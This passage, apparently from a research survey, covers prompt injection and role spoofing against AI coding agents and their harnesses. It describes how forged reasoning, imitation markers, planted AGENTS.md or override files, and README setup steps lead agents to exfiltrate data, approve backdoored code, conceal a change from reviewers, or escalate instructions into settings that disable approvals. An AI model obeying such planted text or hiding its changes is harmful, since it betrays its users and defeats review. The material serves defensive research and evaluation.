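Supporters of review answer that maintainers often lack the right information. In *Making Agent-Mediated Contributions Governable*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2026) propose giving each repository a manifest that assigns risk levels to kinds of change and specifies the evidence each one needs. The contributor's agent prepares that evidence, the contributor confirms it, and a maintainer makes the final decision. In a test, 15 reviewers named the exact risk label in 37 of 38 cases with the manifest's materials and in 15 of 37 without them. They rated the helpfulness of what they were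 given at 6.14 on a seven-point scale with the manifest's materials and 3.27 without them.

The materials were designed to make the project's risk rules visible, so the test mainly shows that reviewers can apply a classification they are given. It does not show that they would notice a harmful setup step in an otherwise ordinary README. A manifest could still help by sending any change to a setup command to someone who knows the build system.

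#### Signatures and provenance

An author can digitally sign a file with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the contents have not changed since. This would expose a README that someone altered on its way to the user. It would not reveal a harmful command that was already in the file when the author signed it, or a signature made with a stolen key.

Both problems have occurred with software releases. Chiang (2026), in *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects in the AI era*, points out that the malicious releases in two major attacks came from developer accounts that were already trusted. The attacks were the back door in xz, a compression tool used throughout Linux, and Shai-Hulud, a worm that spread through software packages. Knowing the author would not have protected anyone. Chiang sees a greater need for reviewers and for better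 control over permissions.

Provenance records can contain more than a signature, such as which tool produced a change and who approved it, but their value depends on who keeps them. The Linux kernel project asked contributors to add an "Assisted-by" line when an AI tool had helped with a patch. *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (Linux Stans, 2026) reports that only 1,884 of 18,533 changes in one development cycle carried the line, although one maintainer guessed that about 90% of contributors used such tools. Kernel maintainers agreed in October 2026 to drop the requirement. Linus Torvalds, who leads the project, had warned in January that people who send in poor machine-written patches don't label them.

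Records kept by software are harder to omit. Git already stores a name for each change, although contributors can set that name themselves, so a harness would also need to check signatures or the hosting site's account records. It could then apply a user's decision to individual passages. Let A be the set of people who contributed to a passage and T the set whose directions the user accepts. The harness would treat the passage as guidance only if

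A ⊆ T,

which means that everyone in A is also in T. If the project's founder wrote a README section and a stranger later edited it, trusting the founder alone would not be enough. FIDES's integrity labels could carry the list of authors. A stolen account would still pass the test, as would a trusted maintainer who had turned hostile.

For this reason, Churchill would limit what an instruction can do even after the agent accepts it. An agent may follow harmless guidance from a stranger's file, but software that the file cannot change should set the agent's permissions. A README could then lead the agent to run check.sh inside a sandbox, but only the user or operator could give the script access to passwords or the network.

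## Do models track the source of text or its style?

Those who trust trained roles point out that ordinary text cannot produce a special token. Even if an attacker types an imitation, the real markers stay where the harness put them, so the sequence still contains the true role of every passage. Sceptics reply that models infer a passage's role mostly from its style. If they are right, recording whose text an agent may follow has little effect inside the model.

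### Three rules for finding the role

Edelman and colleagues worked out how a two-layer transformer could read the role correctly. In the first layer, each token records whether the token just before it was a real start marker or an imitation. In the second layer, the network looks back for the latest role word, such as "user" or "tool", that follows a start marker. It gives the token at each earlier position j a score and takes its answer almost entirely from the highest. In simplified notation,

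score(j) = κj + β(rⱼ + sⱼ + ηfⱼ).

Here rⱼ is 1 if the token is a role word, sⱼ is 1 if it follows a real start marker, and fⱼ is 1 if it follows an imitation; otherwise each is 0. The large constant β makes a role word after a marker outscore everything else, and the small constant κ gives the latest such word the highest score. If η is 0, the network ignores imitations and finds the true role. If η is 1, imitations count as much as real markers, so the network uses whatever role the attacker wrote.

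The same network can also ignore markers and go by vocabulary. For each token x it computes

ℓ(x) = log(frequency of x in user messages ÷ frequency of x in tool output)

and averages the results over nearby text. A word that is four times as common in user messages scores log 4, or about 1.4. A positive average counts as a user's message.

| Rule | Ordinary conversation | Tool output that sounds like a user | Tool output with imitation markers | Tool output with both |
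|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go by vocabulary | Right | Fooled | Right | Fooled |
| Trust any start marker | Right | Right | Fooled | Fooled |
| Trust only real markers | Right | Right | Right | Right |

All three rules work on ordinary conversations (the vocabulary rule with high probability, if the messages are distinctive enough), so a model could do well in training with any of them. The rules give different results only when an attacker makes the cues conflict.

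### Role probes

Ye and colleagues used role probes to study models' internal computations. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts some property of a token from the list of numbers a model computes at that token. In real conversations, user messages differ from tool output in both label and style, so a probe trained on them could be responding to either.

To avoid this, Ye and colleagues took 250 passages from large collections of ordinary text and placed each one, in turn, inside the markers of five roles: system, user, assistant, tool and reasoning (the working that many models write before they answer). The words were identical under every label, so the probe could learn only the difference that the label makes. It then gives any new token a probability for each role. For the user role, Ye and colleagues call this probability Userness:

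Userness(t) = P(user | hₜ),

where hₜ is the model's internal state at token t.

The researchers first applied the probe to a conversation about growing tomatoes with gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model. The model's reasoning scored an average of 85% for the reasoning role with the correct labels, and 83% after the researchers removed every label. When they put the whole conversation inside a single user message, the reasoning scored 85% as reasoning and 2% as user text.

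Ye and colleagues ran a larger test on 200 conversations with four open-weight models. They measured the Userness of the users' messages under the correct label and again after relabelling them as tool output. In a model that followed labels, relabelling would have reduced Userness to about zero.

| Model | Userness, labelled as user | Userness, labelled as tool | Probability of tool role, labelled as tool |
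|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

The label had some effect in every model, but style had a much larger effect. For system messages, position mattered most. In gpt-oss-20b, unlabelled text at the start of the context scored close to 100% as system text, while a real system message placed 100 tokens in scored about 5%.

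### From role confusion to obedience

A probe shows what a researcher can read from a model's internal state, which may differ from what the model acts on. Ye and colleagues claim that what their probes read is connected to how the model behaves. They use the term role confusion for when text gains a role's authority by imitating that role, and they tested its effect on behaviour in two different settings.

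In one set of chat experiments, researchers had an LLM forge reasoning in the target model's style, concluding that a harmful request was permissible. They sent the forgery and the request together as a user message, and the attacks succeeded 61% of the time. When the LLM rewrote each forgery to keep its argument but remove its style, success fell to 10%. On gpt-oss-20b, replacing a single two-word phrase typical of the model's reasoning lowered success from 61% to 42%. Forgeries that justified the request on absurd grounds, such as the user's clothing, worked about as well as plausible ones. The quality of the argument does not easily explain these results.

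The other experiment tested ordinary injections against an agent running on gpt-oss-20b. The agent had to summarise a web page that contained a command to send out a file of passwords. Ye and colleagues put the same command in 212 different frames. Some stated in plain text that the command came from the user, some copied the chat formats of other models, and some made no claim about its source. They measured Userness only on the command's tokens, not the frame's. Over 1,000 trials, the attack succeeded 2% of the time in the group with the lowest Userness and 70% in the highest.

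Frames that name the user might simply make better attacks, whatever happens inside the model. Ye and colleagues checked this with a logistic regression that held the claimed role constant. Userness still predicted success, with a coefficient of 6.01. A rise of 0.1 in Userness therefore multiplied the odds of success by

e^(6.01 × 0.1) ≈ 1.8.

This makes Userness a good predictor but doesn't prove that it causes obedience, because some other feature of a frame could raise both. The agent trials also used only one fairly small model and varied explicit claims about the text's source rather than its style.

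Ye and colleagues conclude that models misperceive the role of text, rather than merely disregarding a role they perceived correctly. Some evidence suggests otherwise. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (Gupta and Tembey, 2026) cites a study of Qwen3-8B in which Dong and colleagues examined 634 turns where a probe had detected an injection. In 47.0% of them, the model explicitly recognised the risk but still took an action that did nothing to defend against it. Better role perception would not obviously have prevented those failures.

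### Role spoofing and its control condition

Edelman and colleagues study role spoofing, in which an attacker impersonates the user to gain control of a model. They divide the cues a model might rely on into content cues, such as a message's style and meaning, and structure cues, such as the markers around it. To test these separately, they asked models whether a particular snippet had come from a tool. In one version of the test, the content was misleading but there were no fake markers. In the other, the messages contained random web text, which gave no useful content cues, and fake markers indicated the wrong role.

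Misleading content rarely caused errors in Gemini 3.6 Flash, but imitation markers did. GPT-5.4 was more vulnerable to misleading content. Models therefore don't rely on style alone, though few of them seemed to use the real markers. The results also changed with the wording of the question, so they are a poor basis for ranking models.

Edelman and colleagues then combined both kinds of cue in attacks on agents in AgentDojo's office tasks. Counting successful attacks would not have been enough, because a model may refuse a task, or fail at it, whoever asks. They therefore added a control condition in which the real user requested the attacker's task after the original one was finished. The measure of spoofing is

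ratio = success rate when injected ÷ success rate when the user asks.

A ratio of 100% means that the model carried out the attacker's task as often for a forged user as for a real one.

| Model | Ratio | User asks (control) | Injected in tool output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 63.1% | 34.8% | 22.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 65.9% | 65.5% | 43.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 92.6% | 66.6% | 61.7% |
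| GPT-5.4 | 96.2% | 49.8% | 47.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.3% | 46.9% | 45.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 103.6% | 28.6% | 29.7% |

The figure for Opus 5 is within the margin of error of 100%, so it doesn't mean that the model preferred the attacker. Its ratio is much more alarming than its raw rate of 29.7% because Opus 5 has the lowest control rate.

In a simpler test that Edelman and colleagues built, every task could serve as either the user's task or the attacker's. The attack succeeded at least 98.5% of the time against five of six models and 72.5% of the time against Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini's ratio in AgentDojo was among the highest, so resistance in one setting did not carry over to the other.

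Anthropic's figures for Opus 5 look very different. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. On a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, 2.0% succeeded after 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Those tests used different attacks and conditions, and the browser results come from Anthropic's own software. A model that resists nearly every attack in one collection can still fail against a kind of forgery the collection leaves out.

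### Escaped and unescaped text

The ratios in the table depend on a permissive assumption by Edelman and colleagues that the attacker can insert any text into the tool output without it being escaped. Escaping replaces characters such as quotation marks and line breaks with codes, so that a value cannot imitate the formatting around it. AgentDojo normally escapes tool output when converting it to YAML, a plain-text data format. In every condition, the tokenizer still prevented the attacker from inserting real special tokens.

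With AgentDojo's usual YAML, the attack still worked on GPT-5.4, at a ratio of 86.6%, but failed against Opus 5. With JSON, and with the line breaks and quotation marks in the attack escaped, the ratio was 82.6% for GPT-5.4 and 83.6% for Opus 5.

Escaping therefore reduced the problem without removing it. Results also differed between YAML and JSON, even though the real special tokens marked the tool output in both. A model that relied on those tokens should have resisted in either format. Whether the escaping and any plain-text markup in actual harnesses would do better is a separate question.

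### Why training against one cue left the other usable

Edelman and colleagues used a small artificial language to study how a model's rule for identifying speakers changed during training. Users, tools and the model had different word distributions, so vocabulary alone identified most speakers. The two-layer network was trained first on mostly unlabelled text, with plain-text markers on a tenth of it, and then on conversations with real special tokens. By this second stage it resisted imitation markers, but it mistook tool output with a user's vocabulary for user text.

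The researchers next trained the model on messages whose vocabulary didn't match their role, and rewarded the response that fit the true role. The model learned to resist misleading content, but fake markers now fooled it, and attacks that combined both cues still worked. Its attention had shifted from the words of the previous message to the nearest role word after a marker, real or fake.

The formula for the two-layer network helps explain this. The training examples contained misleading vocabulary but no imitation markers, so fⱼ was 0 at every position, and so was ηfⱼ, whatever the value of η. A network that treats imitations as real markers therefore gives the same answers on these examples as a safer one that ignores them, so the training cannot favour the safer network. The earlier text with plain-text markers may even have trained the network to treat them as real.

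Edelman and colleagues found similar results in Qwen3.5-27B, a full-sized model. They fine-tuned one copy against misleading content and another against imitation markers, then asked each copy who sent a passage. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on attacks that were not used in training.

| Test | Original model | Trained against misleading content | Trained against imitation markers |
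|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Misleading content | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Imitations of Qwen's own markers | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Imitations of other markers | 0% | 36.2% | 100% |

The results also give some reason to think training could help. The copy trained against imitation markers resisted seven formats it had never seen, including Qwen's own, so it had learned more than a list of examples. But Edelman and colleagues did not train a copy against both kinds of cue. They also only tested whether models could identify who sent a passage, and a model that answers correctly might still obey the passage when acting as an agent.

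### Probes as detectors

The harness assigns each piece of text a role, and that assignment is still available if the model misidentifies the role. A detector can therefore compare the assigned role with the one the model seems to give the text, and flag any mismatch.

Edelman and colleagues first asked the model who had sent each passage. This worked until they added a sentence to the attack telling the model to attribute everything to a tool. The method then caught none of the attacks on Gemma 4 31B and 25% of those on Qwen3.5-27B, while probes on the models' internal states caught all of the attacks.

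These probes were trained on whole artificial conversations filled with random tokens and containing no attacks. The random tokens remove style as a clue, and the sequence of messages resembles real use more closely than the single messages in Ye and colleagues' method. On each model, the probes raised no false alarms and detected more than 99% of the spoofing attacks that had fooled the model at least once in eight runs.

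If the 2,156 clean samples were independent, finding no false alarms among them would still be compatible with a true rate of about 0.14% (3 ÷ 2,156). None of the three sources was built to test project documentation, which is full of short commands that may resemble a user's messages. A role probe also has nothing to detect when an attack doesn't imitate anyone, as with the hostile repository's advice to run check.sh.

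Gupta and Tembey of Operant AI obtained much weaker results with an adapted role probe. They compared 2,000 attacks on each of two models with 1,000 harmless prompts. The probe's AUROC was 0.707 on a Qwen model and 0.770 on a Gemma model, where guessing would score 0.5. Counting only successful attacks raised it to 0.822 and 0.802, respectively. But their probe measured resemblance to system text instead of user text, and many of the attacks did not impersonate a user. The study therefore tests how well role probes work as general detectors and does not strictly replicate either earlier method.

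Most other probes learn to recognise injections directly, and they can pick up the wrong signal. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) tested such probes on six open-weight models in AgentDojo. A classifier given only seven numbers about message position and length, and nothing from the model, scored an AUROC between 0.91 and 0.98 on the usual test. The injections came at predictable moments and made the tool output longer, so the classifier could succeed without detecting any instruction.

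Kale and Vishwanath then retrained their probes with harmless counterparts to each attack. Some counterparts were the same moment in a conversation without the injection, and others had the attack's formatting but a harmless message.

| Harmless text flagged, median of six models | Standard probe | Probe trained with harmless counterparts |
|---|---|---|
| Same moment without the injection | 80% | 17% |
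| Harmless message in the attack's formatting | 98% | 11% |
| Harmless instruction to a human reader | 90% | 33% |

The last row matters most for documentation because a README consists largely of ordinary instructions to people, and even the better probe flagged a third of those. In applications absent from training, the better probe flagged only 15% of such instructions, but it also detected only 58% of attacks in plain text, compared with 95% for the standard probe.

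These rates are for the default threshold. Kale and Vishwanath estimate that, out of a million tool outputs, the standard probe would send 315,000 to a slower second check and the better probe would send 74,000. At one second per check, this would take 88 hours for the standard probe and 21 for the better one. Raising the threshold until only 1% of normal outputs in the training applications were flagged avoided most of this checking. The better probe still caught 95% of the attacks that had fooled the agent, and 82% in new applications.

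Detectors that read only the text have similar trouble with tool output. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) reports false-alarm rates on harmless tool outputs ranging from zero to over 90%, depending on the detector. One detector, ProtectAI v2, flagged 0.5% of web pages but 30.1% of the tool outputs in AgentDojo, so its good results on ordinary text did not predict its behaviour in an agent.

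Developers already use probes despite these problems. Kale and Vishwanath report that Anthropic runs prompt-injection probes on tool outputs across many of its products, and Edelman and colleagues mention their use with Opus 5. Both accounts describe probes for injected instructions, not role probes. Neither study tested attacks optimised against a probe. Earlier research has shown that an attacker can adjust a text until a model's internal state looks harmless, so the near-perfect results may not hold under such attacks.

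### A test of whether models can learn the source

Current models do not reliably use the mark that special tokens provide. Every model that Edelman and colleagues attacked in AgentDojo carried out forged requests at least 63% as often as real ones, and the probes suggest why. But none of these experiments shows that a model cannot learn to use the mark. The two-layer construction proves that a network can represent the correct rule, and the retrained Qwen model came closer to following it on imitation markers. Edelman and colleagues also cite a study by Zhan and colleagues in which imitation markers were less effective than real special tokens on several open-weight models, so those models must have given the real ones some extra weight.

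A decisive experiment would train one model against both kinds of cue, perhaps with source embeddings as well, and grade its actions as an agent. Researchers would then give it an identically worded request twice, once in a real user message and once in tool output that the user had not asked it to follow, changing only the real special tokens. A model that tracks the source would carry out nearly all the requests from the user and almost none from the tool. If it followed 90% of the user's requests and 1% of the tool's, the ratio of the tool rate to the user rate would be 1.1%. The user rate has to stay high, because a model that refused everything would also follow few injections.

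The test attacks should include whole families of cues left out of training, such as position in the context or forged reasoning, and adaptive attackers should have a stated number of tries to find others. If the ratio stayed near zero, that would be strong evidence that the model had learned to read the real markers. If each new family of cues worked until someone added it to the training data, the sceptics would have the better explanation, at least for that training method.

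## Do agent programs give each text the right authority?

Even a model that passed this test would depend on the harness to label each text correctly. If the harness puts a stranger's text in the system role, a model that follows the labels perfectly will give that text more authority than the user's messages. Programmers can find and correct such mistakes without retraining the model.

### Context privilege escalation

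Li and colleagues, who describe each source of context by its content, role and scope, use the term context privilege escalation for text that gains authority on its way into the context. Suppose an attacker controls source j, and the same or similar content turns up in source k. In role escalation, the second source has a higher role:

ρ_j < ρ_k and s_j ≃ s_k.

In scope escalation, the second source lasts longer or applies more widely:

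σ_j < σ_k and s_j ≃ s_k.

For example, an agent might read the check.sh sentence on a web page, where it is tool output and disappears when the session ends. If the agent saves it in the user's personal instruction file, the sentence gains a higher role and a wider scope, because it will return in every later session, in every project.

In this example the model made the mistake by obeying the web page once. But a harness can also promote text on its own if it collects the text automatically and gives it a role with high authority. Training the model to distrust tool output doesn't prevent this, because the text never appears as tool output.

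### What the harnesses loaded

Li and colleagues built a program to find out what text each harness loads. An LLM read the harness's source code and listed possible sources. The program then planted a random string in each source, ran the harness, intercepted its request to the model and checked which role the string arrived in. To measure scope, it launched the harness twice in one project and once in another folder. A string that appeared in all three runs belonged to a user-wide source.

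The program identified 463 sources in the twelve harnesses. It set aside 161, mostly because an attacker could not put arbitrary text in them, and failed to build a working test for another 20. Li and colleagues describe the remaining 282 as vulnerable, meaning that planted text reached the model, not that an attack succeeded. Of these, 183 entered the context in the system role and only 30 as tool output. Many of the 183, such as the user's own settings, should have a high role.

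The roles of four kinds of text are easier to judge. The table shows how four harnesses treated them, according to the September 2026 study. A skill is a short instruction file for a particular task, often published by a stranger. A dash means the study lists no such source.

| Text | Codex 0.120.0 | Claude Code 2.1.88 | Gemini CLI 0.39.0 (nightly) | Cline 3.77.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project instruction file | User | User | System, or user if loaded on demand | System |
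| Recent commit messages | – | System | – | – |
| Listing of the project's file names | – | – | User | User |
| Skill names and descriptions | Developer | User | System | System |

Vendors agree little on how much authority to give instruction files. Cline delivers the file as a system message, so a model that follows the instruction hierarchy will prioritize it over the user's explicit request. Under the AGENTS.md format's rules, the user's request should take priority.

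Claude Code's handling of commit messages is the clearest error. When it started in a Git repository, it put the five latest commit messages in the system prompt. If a maintainer used it to review a stranger's pull request, the stranger's commit message would therefore have more authority than the maintainer's own request, even if the maintainer later rejected the change. In the researchers' demonstration, GitHub's default view cut off the message before the injected part, so a maintainer who had read all the code could still have missed it.

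File names carry less text, but an attacker can write a sentence as a file name or spread it across the names of nested folders. When the agent lists the directory, the sentence enters its context even if the agent never opens a file.

A harness can also choose the wrong file. If a project contains a file called AGENTS.override.md, Codex loads it in place of the AGENTS.md beside it. Li and colleagues set up an automated Codex reviewer for a web server and submitted a pull request that put a back door in one folder and added an override file excluding that folder from review. The harness loaded the submitter's file as the project's instructions, and the model followed them, found no vulnerability and approved the change. When the researchers submitted the same code without the override file, the model again followed the project's instructions and reported the back door.

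### Tags made of ordinary text

Special tokens separate one message from the next, but a harness often puts text from several sources in a single message. Gemini CLI's system message, for example, can hold the user's personal instructions, the project's instructions and descriptions of skills written by other people. Nearly all the harnesses mark each part with XML-style tags, which are labels in angle brackets at the start and end of a passage.

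These tags are ordinary text, so the author of a skill description can type them too. The author could close the description early, add an instruction, and open a new description after it. The harness would then send exactly the same characters as if it had written the instruction itself between two descriptions, which can leave even a perfect model no way to tell the two cases apart. A forged special token still leaves the real boundary in place for a model to use, though models may overlook it, as Edelman and colleagues found.

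Tags in a model's output can also cause trouble. Cline prompted the model to request tools by writing tags in its reply, then searched the reply for them. Li and colleagues tested this with a user who asked Cline to look at a GitHub issue and print any prompt injection instead of following it. The model identified the injection and printed it, as asked. The attack still succeeded, because Cline could not distinguish a quotation from a tool request. It treated the printed injection as a request and wrote two files. Cline would load one as a system message in later sessions, and the other changed Cline's settings so that later commands needed no approval.

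### Instructions that outlive a session

To test escalation through the agent's own actions, Li and colleagues paired each lower source with the higher ones it might reach, which gave 1,761 possible paths. In the first round of each test, they planted an instruction in the lower source for the agent to copy a second instruction into the higher one. They then deleted the original and gave the agent an unrelated task. With GPT-5.5, the copied instruction reached the higher source on 1,315 paths and changed the agent's behaviour on 1,034 of them.

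The copied instructions were harmless, such as adding a greeting to the reply, so a model might refuse more often if they were plainly malicious. But they were also simple and automatically written, and a skilled attacker could probably write more effective ones.

Sandboxes did not always contain the escalation. Gemini CLI's built-in memory tool could write to the user's personal instruction file even when the sandbox confined the agent to one project, so an instruction saved from a hostile project would remain after the project was deleted. Ten of the twelve harnesses also let the agent change the harness's configuration when the user had turned off approvals, while Claude Code and Aider still asked first.

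Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *AutoRedClaw*, studied the same problem in personal assistants that keep instructions and memories in files for long periods. They tested separately whether outside text could get into these files and whether text already there could cause harm. Across seven harnesses and four models, most combinations failed in more than half of the 330 test cases. The combinations that did better were markedly less useful. An automated attacker generated the cases and the researchers kept those that passed a trial run, so the failure rates measure vulnerability to selected attacks rather than the risk in an average session.

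### What vendors have changed

Li and colleagues reported their findings to the vendors or maintainers of all twelve harnesses. OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged the findings, and versions of Codex, Gemini CLI and Cline released since then include mitigations. Li and colleagues don't specify which versions these are or which problems they fix, so a user can't conclude that any particular row of the table is out of date.

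The researchers also ask vendors to publish a context manifest, which lists everything the harness loads and gives each item's role, scope and loading conditions. Most sources of environment information, such as commit messages and file listings, were undocumented. A manifest would let users and outside researchers notice a wrong role without reverse-engineering the program, though it would not correct the role.

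### NVIDIA's test and OpenAI's reply

Harnesses usually load AGENTS.md on the assumption that the project's maintainers wrote it. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes a test in which a third-party library that the project depended on wrote the file instead.

NVIDIA's security team wrote a small program that printed a greeting and depended on a malicious library. A user then asked Codex to change the greeting. When Codex built the project, the library's code ran, detected that it was inside Codex, and created an AGENTS.md file. The file contained instructions for the agent to add a five-minute delay to the program and not mention it. Codex added the delay. It also asked AI summarisers, in a comment, not to mention the change, to try to keep it out of the description a reviewer would read.

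According to an AI-generated summary on NVIDIA's page, OpenAI acknowledged the report but concluded that the attack did not significantly raise the risk beyond that of any compromised dependency. NVIDIA concedes that the attacker must already be able to run code in the build environment. Such an attacker could have put the delay directly in the program or made the library slow.

OpenAI's reply is a good answer to the claim that AGENTS.md gave the attacker access to the project, but the instruction file still helps the attacker in three ways. The library's author doesn't need to know how each victim's program is organised, because the agent can work out where the change belongs. The change also reaches the reviewer as part of the agent's own work, described by an agent that has been told to conceal it. And if the agent has tools or credentials that the build environment lacks, the file lets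 the attacker use them. In NVIDIA's test, the agent had no internet access but could still prepare a pull request.

How much an attacker gains from the file therefore depends on whether the agent has more access than the code it builds. If both run with the same permissions, the file mainly makes the attack easier to carry out and hide. If the build runs in a tight sandbox and the agent does not, the attacker can use the file to get around the sandbox. A harness could block this route by reading the instruction files before it runs any project code and ignoring later changes to them until the user approves. The project would still need to remove the malicious library.

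### Forged authorship inside tool results

Roles apply to whole messages, but one tool result can contain information of very different reliability. When an agent fetches the comments on a GitHub issue, for example, the tool result contains both the commenters' names, which GitHub supplies, and the text that the commenters wrote.

Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, exploited this mixture. They wrote comments containing punctuation that resembled the end of one record and the start of another, followed by a maintainer's name and a further comment. Ordinary software would read the whole thing as one comment from a stranger. A model may read it as two, the second from the maintainer. In simplified notation, where I is the instructions, T the trusted data, U the untrusted data and A the attacker's text, the attack works if

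M(I, T, U + A) ≈ M(I, T + A, U).

The model M then acts as though the attacker's text were part of the trusted data. It still works on the user's task, so a defence that looks for a change of task has little to detect. Choi and colleagues used this method to get Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI to run commands from a comment forged to look like a maintainer's.

Across six models, the forgeries succeeded 31.3–43.3% of the time when the data was in JSON format. Escaping the punctuation did not reliably help, because a model, unlike a database's parser, can treat an escaped quotation mark as a real one. In agents with recent defences, conventional injected instructions succeeded at most 0.7% of the time, but forged data succeeded up to 50.0%. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic acknowledged the reports.

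The results matter for the proposal that an agent follow only passages written by people the user trusts. This rule works if software takes each writer's name from GitHub's records and checks whether the user trusts that person. If the model has to read the names from the same text as the comments, an attacker can insert a trusted name there.

### Planted instruction files

Reports from October 2026 suggest that attackers have begun to plant instruction files. The best-documented case comes from Forever Security, which sells protection for AI agents. On 22 October, the company reported finding a malicious AGENTS.md in a customer's Downloads folder (Mynavi News, *CodexとClaude Codeに攻撃の恐れ、悪意ある指示ファイルで不正コード実行*, 2026). The customer's coding agent had tried to install a package from a known malware campaign, and Forever's software had blocked the attempt.

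The firm then tried the attack itself and reported a success rate of more than 90% against Codex, according to Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026). Codex follows an AGENTS.md only in a folder it trusts, but it trusts Downloads once the user has worked there. The file was long and disguised as dull engineering guidelines, which mattered because Codex refused a short request to install the package. Before installing anything, Codex changed a settings file that applies to the whole computer, so the attacker's command ran in every later session. In Li and colleagues' terms, the instruction escalated from one folder to the user's entire machine.

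Claude Code was harder to fool. The researchers wrote a different file for it, which presented a settings change as part of a company's network setup. Claude Code made the change in about half the tests, and then sent its requests and the user's login token to the researchers' server.

All of these rates come from the firm's own tests, and it has a commercial interest in the danger. Clubic's *Codex et Claude Code peuvent être piégés par un fichier* mentions only one independent check, in which the news site Bleeping Computer confirmed that a web page could save a harmless file in Downloads without asking. *AGENTS.md in Downloads* (David, 2026) reports that Forever could not establish how the customer's file had arrived, so it remains unproven that a website planted it. The circumstances are at least common enough to matter, since Clubic also reports that half of Forever's customers sometimes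 start an agent in Downloads.

OpenAI's reply to NVIDIA would not apply here, because the malicious library in NVIDIA's case could already run code on the computer. A website that saves a text file cannot do that until the instruction file gives it access.

The evidence of a wider campaign is weaker. *A daily scan for poisoned agent-config files* (2026), a blog post by the company Workloft, reports that the security firm JFrog found 42 repositories with malicious AGENTS.md files. This second-hand figure comes without an explanation of how JFrog found or checked the repositories, so it can't support an estimate of how common they are.

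Attackers can exploit skills in a similar way, and several harnesses place skill descriptions in the system role. Ox Security, another security vendor, examined 542,207 open-source components between July and October 2026. Among the agent skills it flagged as suspicious, 26% used prompt injection or hid instructions in a tool's description, and none ran code on installation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path*. This suggests that a scanner looking for malicious code would miss many of the attacks that use skills.

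### Ordinary bugs and what remains

Developers can fix most of the faults in the harnesses with ordinary changes. A harness can put commit messages and file names into the context as tool output, or leave them out until the agent needs them. When an agent reviews a pull request, it can load its instruction files from the project's main branch, which the maintainers control, instead of from the pull request. A harness can also escape tags inside other people's text, require approval before the agent edits its own settings, and send authors' names separately from what they wrote.

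The planted file in Downloads is harder to classify. A harness could ask for approval before it loads a downloaded instruction file, as operating systems already do before they run a downloaded program. Forever argues that vendors have nothing to patch, according to TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware*, because an agent that obeys the AGENTS.md in its folder is working as designed, but this overlooks that safeguard. If the user approves the file, though, or clones a hostile repository and trusts its folder, "project instructions" is the correct label, and the remaining mistake is the user's.

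An attack through a README can also work when the agent program labels every text correctly. In an example from The Hacker News (2026), the README recommends running the project's security checker before opening a pull request, and the user asks the agent to test the project's security. The agent correctly receives the README as tool output, but it still runs the attacker's program because a security checker seems relevant to the task. Anthropic had already released three patches in six months against attacks through configuration files, but this attack doesn't need one. AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* likewise describes attacks on Claude Code and Codex that need no skills, plugins or configuration files.

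## Can a harmful setup step be told from a useful one?

Someone who asks an agent to set up a project usually wants it to do what the README recommends. A harmful step in that README fits the request just as well as the useful steps do. The instruction hierarchy ranks instructions that conflict, but here the harmful step doesn't conflict with any other instruction.

Suppose the user writes, "Set up this project so I can contribute," and the README contains the sentence about scripts/check.sh. Both the IH-Challenge formula and OpenAI's Model Spec allow the agent to run the script, even when the harness labels the README correctly and the model respects the label. An agent that ignored the README could not install the project, so it has to judge the step itself.

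### ReadSecBench

Kao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this case in *You Told Me to Do It* with a benchmark, ReadSecBench. They collected 500 README files from GitHub projects with at least 10 stars, 100 for each of five programming languages. In each file's setup or requirements section, they added a step that would send private data to an outsider or remove the traces afterwards. One annotator inserted each step, and two others judged whether it was plausible for that project. Agreement among the three was 0.82 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

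The main experiments used Anthropic's computer-use agent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. The agent could use a terminal, open files and connect to the internet. For each experiment, the researchers averaged the results from three random samples of 200 files, drawn from a set of 500. An attack succeeded only if the private data reached an outside server that the researchers controlled. It failed if the agent refused, ignored the step, or uploaded a placeholder or the wrong file.

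The highest success rate in any condition was 85%. The project's programming language and the position of the step in the file made little difference.

Direct commands, the normal wording for setup instructions, worked best, followed by appeals to team practice or company policy. Suggestions were the least effective. The agent refused them more often and, according to its logs, sometimes skipped them as optional.

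Kao and colleagues also moved the harmful step from the README to a linked file, up to five links away. The table shows how many of seven trials succeeded for three ways of sending the same kind of data.

| How the data left the computer | In the README | 1 link | 2 links | 3 links | 4 links | 5 links |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied to a remote server by a shell command | 6 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 6 | 4 |
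| Uploaded through an application | 6 | 7 | 7 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Emailed | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The researchers conclude that one link makes the agent less cautious and that longer chains make it more cautious. In this table, the attack succeeded in only one more trial with one link than with none, and six successes in seven trials are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 42% to over 99%. But their averages over the larger draws show the same pattern. They recommend letting agents follow at most one level of links, but the attacks succeeded at least as often one link away as in the README, so an attacker could put the harmful step one link away.

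The difference between email and the other two methods is too large to dismiss so easily. The agent rarely sent the data by email but usually sent it by the other methods, even though the data leaves the computer in all three cases. Kao and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to be careful with email but not with equivalent file operations. If so, it was reacting to the type of action rather than to where the data would end up.

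### Other models and agents

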